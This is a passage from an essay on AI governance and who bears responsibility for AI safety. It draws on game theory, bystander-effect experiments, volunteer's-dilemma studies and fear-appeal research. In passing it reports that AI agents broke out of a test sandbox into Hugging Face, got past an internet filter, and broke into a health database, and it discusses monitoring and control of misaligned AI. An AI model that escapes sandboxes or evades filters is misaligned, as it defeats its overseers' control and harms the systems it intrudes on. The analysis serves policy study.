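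A few months is a short time for a legislature. Governments took 21 months to agree on a safety convention after the *Titanic* sank. If Amodei is right about how soon a swarm of agents could take over the internet, governments moving at that speed would act too late.

The Medicare case also exposes a gap in the reporting rules. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report, far less than the three months that Australia waited. But the report goes to New York, so an Australian minister would still depend on somebody passing the news on.

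### The circle of referral

Ben Rhodes, who was deputy national security adviser to President Obama, spent the week before the accord at meetings around the UN General Assembly. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, published on 26 September, Rhodes (2026) describes his impression that everyone was putting the responsibility on someone else. The heads of AI companies say only government can slow them down, while the government says the market will determine the pace. Both say the race with China would keep them from stopping even if they wanted to. Rhodes calls this powerlessness "an illusion".

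The public record supports much of this, but some of it needs correcting. Amodei wanted government support so that rivals could legally slow down together, but each company can already slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this year. The companies can fairly say that only government can slow all of them.

The government hands responsibility back to the companies more directly than Rhodes described. When Trump signed the accord, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", rather than appealing to the market. So when the companies ask the government for rules, it responds by praising them. The June order is a partial exception because it asks for time to examine models before their release.

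China appears on both sides, but for different reasons. Amodei cites authoritarian rivals as a reason to keep building, though his plan also ends in an agreement with them. The White House's website says the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and that "our Nation will win". That passage doesn't name China, and it expresses ambition more than regret. Rhodes also recounts that Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage at a technology conference and told the audience that robots would not take over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said. If Trump believes that, he doesn't need competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

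Rhodes would start with safety tests before release, compulsory incident reports and clear prohibitions. If the government refuses, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a significant slowdown. He takes the backlash against data centres as evidence that the public wants regulation. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count in which voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November. These voters acted without waiting for the federal government, but Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cite electricity bills, water and air pollution. A legislator can learn little from those votes about what the public thinks of alignment.

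### When the excuse is also true

The people in the circle can reply that they face a real coordination problem. A speaker in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* uses the careful companies' defence for one of the field's leading scientists, arguing that the scientist would not make the world safer by leaving to become a professor. Fortunato applies the same reasoning to governments, which want oversight but fear holding back firms they regard as national assets.

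How hard it is to get developers to slow down depends on what one gains by racing alone. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down. Each scores 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a developer that slows down while the other races scores 0. If the lone racer scores 4, each developer scores higher by racing whatever the other does, and only enforcement will stop them.

But a rushed superintelligence might also destroy whoever builds it. Suppose the lone racer therefore scores 2 instead of 4. If *q* is the chance that the other developer will slow down, slowing down earns 3*q* on average, and racing earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Slowing down is better whenever *q* is above one half, so each side needs only enough confidence that the other will slow down. Chip monitoring and inspections can supply that confidence. Disagreements about the danger therefore matter a great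 deal to the treaty story. If a leader thinks the winner will be safe, the lone racer still scores 4, and promises won't be enough to make slowing down the better choice.

The reply is a good defence of a company that refuses to stop alone, but a weak defence of a company or government that does nothing to make a joint stop easier. Some steps towards a joint stop need no agreement from a rival. Engineers can develop ways to monitor chips, and a company can promptly tell a foreign government that the company's agent has broken into a health database. The White House doesn't need to wait for Beijing before telling American labs how far they may lawfully coordinate.

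## The view that the outcome is open and many institutions must act

In accounts that treat the outcome as open, people will decide how AI turns out, largely through institutions that already exist. On this view, catastrophe is not a near certainty, but neither ordinary training nor a careful company is likely to be enough to prevent it. These accounts include many jobs that institutions can start now. A hospital, for example, can find out this week which of its computers an AI agent could break into, and start fixing them without waiting for the US or Chinese government.

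### Why powerful AI might still be normal

The best-known account of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Each step limits how fast change can happen, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on later steps. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only move them to harder roads as they became safer. Hospitals have good reason to be slow too. One tool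 for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that intelligence alone doesn't give a system the power to change the world, because people decide what it can access. A very clever AI still can't empty a company's bank account if the bank requires a manager's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor want engineers to give each system only the access it needs, audit it before use and monitor it afterwards. They expect more and more jobs to consist of this supervision.

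They apply the same reasoning to criminals who misuse AI. A model drafting an email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but mail filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the fraud. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though they don't oppose alignment research.

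This account is attractive because software firms, employers, regulators, courts and professional bodies can all help prevent harm, and if one of them fails another may succeed. Safety doesn't depend on one company, or on two more votes in a committee. Better defences against fraud and disease are also worth having even if the forecast is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures lack this advantage. If governments concentrate power to contain a superintelligence that never arrives, they will have weakened the institutions people need to deal with ordinary harms.

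### Stopping at tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre also calls the outcome a choice, although he expects unchecked development to end with AI replacing humanity. In *Keep the Future Human*, which he first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2025, he asks governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Companies could go on building powerful tools. He proposes four measures:

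- Companies would account for the computation they use to train and run AI, and governments would check the figures.
- Governments would cap that computation by law, with help from controls built into chips. The cap on training would be 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than in MIRI's draft treaty.
- Legislators would make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.
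- Regulators would set safety standards that become stricter as systems become more capable.

Aguirre's summary of the essay cites limits that governments have already imposed on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He differs from MIRI mainly in what he offers the people who agree to stop. They would keep a very large AI industry and could go further later, after strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue. He gives no date for imposing the caps, but they would have to be in place before anyone built the system they are meant to prevent.

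### Tasks without owners

Narayanan and Kapoor's original proposals were broad. Shin (2025), summarising the essay for a group of machine learning practitioners, lists four kinds of policy: protecting democratic institutions, building technical and governmental capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that help if it stays under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor gave their most specific list in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

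| Task | Who would do it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Pass laws, fund defences, run early-warning systems and tell organisations about new threats | The federal government | No date |
| Use AI to search for security flaws in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses | Not named | No date |
| Pay outside experts to report flaws, and not only in tech companies' products | Not named | No date |
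| Screen orders for synthetic biology and track access to dangerous materials | Not named | Now |
| Have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help | Not named | Now |

A hospital's head of security would know what to do with most of these tasks, but the list leaves out who pays for them and whether anyone will notice if she does nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan say that these organisations "currently lack the capacity for defense", so naming the hospital as responsible would not be enough, and someone with money has to take on the work for it.

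Other calls for resilience are much vaguer. In 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed hundreds of technology experts, who mostly wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" and a response by "leaders of all walks of life". No particular leader can tell from this what to do, and shared work can go undone as a result. A paper from the research organisation RAND is more specific, dividing the work among individuals, firms, infrastructure operators, and local, state and national governments. It also gives a selfish reason to act, because a firm or country that copes well with AI accidents may gain an advantage over those that don't.

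A few bodies have taken on part of the work. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend heavily on cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford it, and on protective equipment and air cleaning against biological threats. Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient. They admit that building resilience takes many more actors than restricting AI companies does, and that the federal government isn't known for being good at this kind of work. They have also become less positive about progress. In slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026 they were both calling the government's record on resilience underwhelming.

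In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants people to use it to build defences. For example, when a frontier model can first find flaws in hospital software, hospitals have roughly until an ordinary laptop can do the same to fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a much shorter interval, since they put open models only months behind the most capable closed ones.

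### Whether AI is moving too fast for this

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made the most detailed reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and the cautious ones hardly matter, and cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor answered with an American Medical Association survey. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but that included transcribing notes, and the proportion who used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 per cent in a year. Counting users can't settle the disagreement, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot once a month counts the same as one who relies on it for every patient.

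The economic evidence still favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson disagreed with them about safety but accepted that average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent fit the idea of a normal technology. In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), described people's adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring.

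But the AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI labs, governments and armed forces, which these speed limits hardly affect. A lab can use its newest model as soon as it works. Shin's group made a similar point about the military, which the original essay largely leaves out and which works in secret with little oversight. Courts, regulators and professional bodies have the least influence there.

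The team disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly over recursive self-improvement. It expects AI that improves itself to become capable enough to overcome the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, in laws, organisations and the physical world, so a better design doesn't remove them. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improvement would be no exception to the usual pattern, though he and Kapoor had conceded in a footnote to their guide that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived.

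In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will repeatedly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by frontier agents. This is useful evidence that agents can't yet fully automate research, but it doesn't contradict Amodei's statement that AI has begun to speed up development of the next generation. A lab can go much faster if agents write the code and run the experiments while people choose the questions.

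Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want "dramatic institutional change". This is consistent with their original view, which predicted slow effects, not slow progress. That prediction also makes the view hard to refute. They had written in their guide that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of the view, so critics need to look at harm rather than benchmark scores.

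The harm of 2026 counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They had argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives people and institutions many chances to influence the outcome. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, before any customer could take precautions. A defender can fairly say that the sandbox was badly built and that giving agents less access is ordinary engineering. But in that case the lab had to do the important work, and the regulators, courts and professions that would act later had no opportunity to do theirs.

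Control without alignment also looks harder than it did in 2025. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A spy agency needs good passwords, but it also has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy, which no password policy can detect. OpenAI's monitoring quickly caught the agent that got past an internet filter in September, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but staff were much slower to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't answer the project's response point by point. They thought it mostly didn't address their arguments, and said moderated conversations had been more productive.

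### Attackers don't wait for diffusion

Thompson objects that AI can be normal for the economy and still abnormally dangerous, because it acquires abilities that even its developers didn't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they rely on defenders being able to use the same tools as attackers. They never relied on slow adoption to stop attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganising anything. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can, and these became mainly defensive tools because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when teenagers took down major websites.

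This answer is right about software companies, which can repair their products quickly, but it is weaker for the organisations on the list of tasks. If hospitals and government offices take years to adopt anything, they will also take years to adopt defences, while attackers start at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Slow diffusion gives workers time to adjust, but leaves these organisations exposed for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition and say that good defences will take investment and planning, so the question of who will pay remains.

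oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular "because people would like it to be true". The word "normal" may encourage this. Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant that there was nothing to see, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, attacks the word from the opposite direction, as a critic of AI in education who doesn't want people to accept it as normal at all.

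### How much has to be coordinated

Kapoor and Narayanan think limits like Aguirre's are brittle. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to control open models, then ordinary access to commercial ones, and perhaps where researchers may travel. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

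The point about rivals catching up is weaker against Aguirre's cap than against attempts to keep existing abilities secret. Rivals can match the frontier within months because somebody has already reached it, and under a cap there would be no new frontier to match. The point about more efficient training is a stronger objection to his proposal. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after three years a run of 10²⁷ operations would produce what once took 8 × 10²⁷, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep capability from rising.

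Aguirre says the limits need international cooperation, "but less than one might think". His reason, taken from the title of a later essay, is that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, a country that wins the race gains nothing. In the earlier example of two developers, racing would then score 0 whether one or both did it. Each developer would do at least as well by slowing down, whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other. But leaders will slow down for this reason only if they believe it, and the White House still describes AI as a race that America will win.

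Resilience needs many more participants than a cap, but most of its tasks are worth doing even if others neglect theirs. If half the country's hospitals repair their systems, those hospitals are safer, whereas a cap that half the frontier labs obey may achieve very little. Screening synthetic biology orders is an exception, because an attacker turned away by nine suppliers can buy from the tenth. That task needs a law in every country where such suppliers operate, which is much closer to the kind of agreement Aguirre wants.

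## Whether sharing responsibility reduces what people do

Kapoor and Narayanan would give safety work to thousands of hospitals, and the manager of any one of them may assume that a government agency or a software company is already handling the problem. The other accounts of AI also give most listeners someone else to rely on. For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have studied whether people do less when others could act instead, mostly by staging small emergencies or paying people to play games. These experiments did not involve AI, so applying their results to it takes some care.

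### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Later researchers found no evidence of so many idle witnesses, but by then the story had inspired an experiment. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each of 72 students alone in a room to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not know what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor.

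Eighty-five per cent of the students who thought nobody else could hear reported the seizure before the recording cut out after about two minutes. The figure was 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Everyone who thought they were the only listener reported it eventually, but only 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening ever did. Darley and Latané thought that a larger audience spreads the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and lets each listener assume that someone else has already gone for help.

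The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still trying to decide what to do. Participants also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected them, although the results show that it had. A survey that asked people why they do nothing about AI would probably miss this effect, because people don't notice it in themselves.

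In one variation of Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, the other listener was supposedly a medical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five participants still reported the seizure. Five people are too few to prove much, but Darley and Latané sensibly explained that anybody can walk down a corridor and fetch help. People can often report a deceptive AI model without the expertise to fix it, so the presence of experts is a poor reason to keep quiet.

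A victim needs only one listener to help. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Using the figures for the first two minutes, that chance is 85 per cent with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five, so the larger number of listeners almost exactly makes up for each one being less likely to help. But help comes later with more listeners. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a victim with one listener had about a 50 per cent chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance.

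### When people can see the danger

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies from the 1960s to 2010 and confirmed that people help less when others are present, though the effect is weaker when they think the situation is dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in the British magazine *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man turn violent and could go to help a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large, 44 per cent of those who were alone went to help, against 40 per cent of those who had company.

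Footage from street cameras is even more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, examined 219 recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91 per cent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would do so by about 10 per cent. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as help, and the cameras covered city centres, where many people had probably been drinking. The recordings also don't show whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone. On average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders stepped in, so most people did leave it to others.

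A fight in the street is easy to recognize as an emergency, but the seizure was less clear. When Darley and Latané asked 65 participants what had crossed their minds, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had thought it might be a fake. AI is more like the seizure, because informed people disagree about whether there is an emergency at all. When people are unsure, they look at how others react, and if everyone seems calm they conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It would fit Mowshowitz's account of Coxon's resignation, in which many people had privately shared the fear and one public statement led them to admit it.

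### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also leave a job to others through calculation. In Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), each of *N* people gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them does a job that costs the volunteer *c*, less than *b*. Each person would prefer that someone else do the job, but would rather do it themselves than have nobody do it.

Suppose that the people are all alike and can't talk to one another, so that each volunteers with the same probability *p*. Someone who volunteers gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who doesn't gets *b* only if at least one of the other *N* − 1 people volunteers. In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everybody would switch to the better one:

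1. *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1))
2. so (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*
3. and *p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

The chance that nobody volunteers is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). If the job costs a fifth of what it is worth to each person, the results are:

| People in the group | Chance that a given person volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
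| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

So a large group is more likely to fail than a small one, although in this example the chance of failure never quite reaches 20 per cent, however large the group. People gain nothing on average by waiting for others, because waiting is worth the same to them as doing the job.

Laboratory tests support the model's predictions about individuals much better than its predictions about groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, contrary to the model. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 students each decided once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, everyone in it earned 10 euros, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. When it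 cost 5, 31 per cent of people volunteered in groups of three and 21 per cent in a group of 103, where the model predicts less than 1 per cent. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none.

People differ more than the model assumes. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), participants watched another person lose money second by second until somebody paid to stop it. Most people who were the only possible helper paid at once. With two possible helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer, apparently hoping that someone else would pay. Yet victims in larger groups got help sooner and more often. About 30 per cent of participants never helped, so a victim whose only bystander was one of them got no help. If people end up in groups at random, the chance that nobody in the group would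 ever help falls from 30 per cent with one bystander to 9 per cent with two and less than 1 per cent with four.

These experiments support the claim that people do less when others could act. They don't support the stronger claim that a job goes undone because many people share it, at least when one volunteer is enough. One volunteer is enough for some AI safety work, such as revealing a fault that a company has hidden, but a slowdown needs every leading lab to take part. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 80 per cent chance of slowing down. The chance that at least one does is above 99.9 per cent, but the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. Adding more labs with the same 80 per cent chance would raise the first figure and lower the second.

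### When one person is the obvious choice

If everyone knows who will do the job, the dilemma disappears. The others can safely wait, and that person has a reason to act because nobody else will. People can sometimes work out who that is without talking. If three people see a swimmer in trouble and only one of them can swim, all three know who should go in.

In the equilibrium where everybody chooses at random, people with a lower cost of volunteering are, strangely, less likely to volunteer, because each person's probability of volunteering has to leave the others indifferent between volunteering and not. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested this on students in Mannheim, who each decided as a member of a pair or a group of five. The table gives the results for pairs, with costs as a percentage of the benefit.

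| Own cost | Partner's cost | Predicted to volunteer | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 19% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 7% |

The students did not behave as predicted. They usually left the job to whoever had the lower cost, which avoided much duplicated effort. If the students were paired at random, both would volunteer in 37 per cent of pairs with equal costs, but in only 6 per cent of pairs with costs of 20 and 80. Yet nobody would volunteer in about 15 per cent of pairs in either case. With unequal costs, the student with the lower cost sometimes failed to act, and the partner, who was relying on that student, almost never stepped in. When the costs were 10 and 50, the share of pairs with no volunteer was only about 4 per cent, but one student in each pair could then do the job at almost no cost.

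Results for groups of five were less clear. A student whose cost was 40 when the other four had costs of 50 was hardly more likely to volunteer than a student in a group where everyone had the same cost. A small advantage may not be enough to make someone the obvious choice. Several AI labs are about equally capable, so each can think that another is better placed to go first.

### Whether paid work is different

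Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people on an online job site to rate comments for hate speech. After rating 30 comments, each worker could volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team volunteered, everyone on the team got a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51 and 55 per cent of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and about 93 per cent correctly remembered their team's size.

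The ratings were for real research on hate speech. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra work would serve no purpose beyond the bonus, people in larger teams did volunteer less. Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of free riding. So people who think their work matters may be less inclined to leave it to colleagues, which is encouraging for AI safety because the field attracts many such people. But in a team of 300, about 150 people offered to do a job that needed one. A field that relies on enthusiasm may have no volunteers for its dull problems even when it has plenty for the most attractive ones.

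The workers were also choosing whether to spend a few more minutes on a familiar task, while an engineer deciding whether to delay a product launch has much more at stake.

### Handing the decision to someone else

People can also get rid of responsibility deliberately. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), participants could decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often close to nothing. A participant who hires a stingy agent doesn't have to refuse anyone in person, and the agent can feel that he is only doing his job.

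Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets blamed when one person can hand a decision to another. Students in groups of four had 20 points, worth money, to divide. One student, the dictator, could choose how to split the points or let a second student choose. The points could be split equally, or the dictator and the second student could get nine each and the other two one each. One of those other two could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others in the group.

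When the second student made the selfish choice, the losers mainly punished that student and barely punished the dictator who had handed over the decision. Dictators seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when the losers could punish. The pattern held over ten rounds. Dictators could also shift some blame by letting a die decide, but less than by delegating to the second student.

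In these games the second student had a free choice, but Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports that blame shifts even when the person who receives the decision can choose only between two unfair outcomes. Similarly, if something goes wrong after an AI company releases a system, the public may blame the auditor for the company's decision, even if the auditor had no power to stop it.

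Bartling and Fischbacher point out that politicians have long understood that delegating a decision can shift the blame for it. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. A legislature that gives a regulator a vague mandate can claim credit for acting and let the regulator take the blame for the results. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment shows that avoiding blame can be reason enough to delegate, but not how often politicians delegate for that reason, since they also do so because regulators know more.

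It can be unclear who is responsible for what a large organisation does, even if nobody is trying to avoid responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. One can blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, or the whole organisation, which is unfair to those who objected. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed and could have known.

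Releasing an AI model also involves many hands. One team chooses the training data, another writes the safety tests, a manager approves the launch, and an outside evaluator reads part of the evidence. A customer then gives the model access to a patient database. If the model leaks the records, each can truthfully point to someone else's mistake. An investigator applying Thompson's answer would need records of who knew what and who decided, and the company would have to start keeping them long before the accident.

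### From two minutes to ten years

People who work on AI have years to act and can talk to each other, unlike the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, who were strangers with a few minutes to decide and no way of talking. Institutions can also give a task to a particular person. A lifeguard on a crowded beach can't excuse herself by saying that there were other swimmers, because she has a contract and training. New York's 72-hour rule for reporting AI incidents similarly makes the developer responsible for the report.

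These differences should make diffusion of responsibility weaker in institutions than in the laboratory, but others could make it stronger. Staff don't hear someone choking over an intercom, the harm may be years away, and anyone who speaks up risks their career rather than a moment's embarrassment. OpenAI was slow to stop a training run on 20 September, which shows that having staff on duty isn't always enough, although the cause may have been confusion about the emergency plan rather than diffusion of responsibility. Studies of AI developers are better evidence than any analogy with bystanders, but the experiments suggest where each account of the future is most likely to go wrong.

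### What each account would have to add

If alignment is supposed to happen by default, nobody has the specific job of noticing when it fails. Garriga-Alonso advises people to watch for signs of trouble, but he would need to say who should watch. He would also need to define trouble in advance, or the watchers may hesitate, as the students did when they weren't sure what they were hearing.

The plan to have AI do the safety research delegates the work to a system that nobody can punish. If people can shift some of the blame even to a die, they can probably shift some to an automated researcher too. The plan needs a person who is responsible for the decision to trust the system and can refuse. The company should choose that person before the system is ready, when there is less pressure to say yes.

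Careful companies resemble the students who gave up little by doing the job. Everyone expects them to volunteer, so everyone else stands back. To avoid this, their supporters would have to give someone outside the company a duty to keep checking it even when it seems reliable. A company that drops a safeguard because of a rival should also announce it at once, as OpenAI has promised to do, so that others know it is no longer doing the job. Legislators would then have to decide who takes over.

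MIRI's account names the states that must act, but it gives each citizen the role of one marcher among 100,000. People are more likely to do a job that would obviously go undone without them. PauseAI's local organisers are closer to having such a job when they keep returning to the same representative, because there may be nobody else in the district who does.

"Governments will step in" lets each government wait for another to act. Even "Congress will step in" gives every member 534 colleagues to wait for. An account leaves much less room for waiting if it names the committee chair who could schedule a hearing, the bill and a date. Illinois's law assigns responsibility more specifically than the White House accord, since it says which companies must have an audit and from what year.

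Even in the account that spreads the work most widely, across many institutions, a hospital has little reason to wait for others before it repairs its own computers. Institutions are more likely to wait for one another when one of them could do a job for everybody, such as running an early-warning system or testing whether AI really helps people make dangerous compounds. Kapoor and Narayanan could name a laboratory to run the compound tests and someone to pay for them, and ask both whether they accept.

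## Whether warnings of disaster make people give up

Critics of AI warnings worry that people who hear disaster is coming will conclude that nobody can stop it, and so do nothing. This differs from the inaction of many of Darley and Latané's students, who stayed in their rooms because somebody else might already have gone for help. Forlini raised the worry about Coxon's resignation, and a commenter raised it about MIRI's new strategy, but neither had measurements. Health researchers have measured the effects of deliberately frightening messages since the 1950s, on subjects including tooth decay, cigarettes and dangerous driving. More recently, climate researchers have run some very large experiments.

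### Two ways of dealing with fear

The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, Witte built on an earlier theory in which people respond to a frightening message in one of two ways. In Witte's version, people first judge how serious the threat is to them, then whether they can do anything about it.

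1. She weighs the threat. How bad is lead poisoning, and how likely is it that her own pipes contain lead? If she thinks the harm is slight or her house is safe, she stops reading.
2. If the threat worries her, she weighs what she can do. Does a filter remove lead (response efficacy), and could she afford one and fit it (self-efficacy)?
3. If she thinks the answer to both questions is yes, she deals with the danger and buys a filter.
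4. If she thinks the answer to either is no, she is still frightened, so she deals with the fear. She puts the letter in a drawer, decides that scientists always exaggerate, or gets angry with whoever sent it.

In Witte's terms, buying the filter is danger control and hiding the letter is fear control. Someone controlling her fear can sound like someone who was never afraid, since both may say the problem is overblown. When a person dismisses AI risk, a pollster can't easily tell whether she is controlling her fear or never felt any.

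In this model, a warning fails when people feel more threatened than able to respond. Warnings about AI could fail this way, because a voter may doubt that writing to a legislator would change anything.

Some people conclude from theories like Witte's that a frightening message with no reassurance about what people can do will backfire, leaving its audience less willing to act than if they had never seen it. The claim that doom makes people give up is a version of this. Others conclude only that such a message will work less well than one that includes the reassurance.

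### What frightening messages do on average

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

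The results are expressed as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A *d* of 0 means no effect. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. That chance is 50 per cent when *d* is 0.

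| Messages | Samples | *d* | Chance that the warned person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Said that people could act, or that acting would work | 92 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Said neither | 154 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccine | 82 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 166 | 0.21 | 56% |

Fear appeals had a modest positive effect, which was about twice as large when they included efficacy information. The effect was still positive without that information, which contradicts the claim that fear appeals backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear appeals did harm and found none.

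The meta-analysis also tested an older theory, that a little fear motivates people but a lot makes them turn away. Only 21 samples came from studies with at least three levels of fear, which a fair test needs. High fear worked about as well as moderate fear (*d* = −0.05), but the margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so either could be somewhat more effective. If the result holds for AI, raising the stated chance of extinction from 10 to 99.5 per cent may not make a warning more effective.

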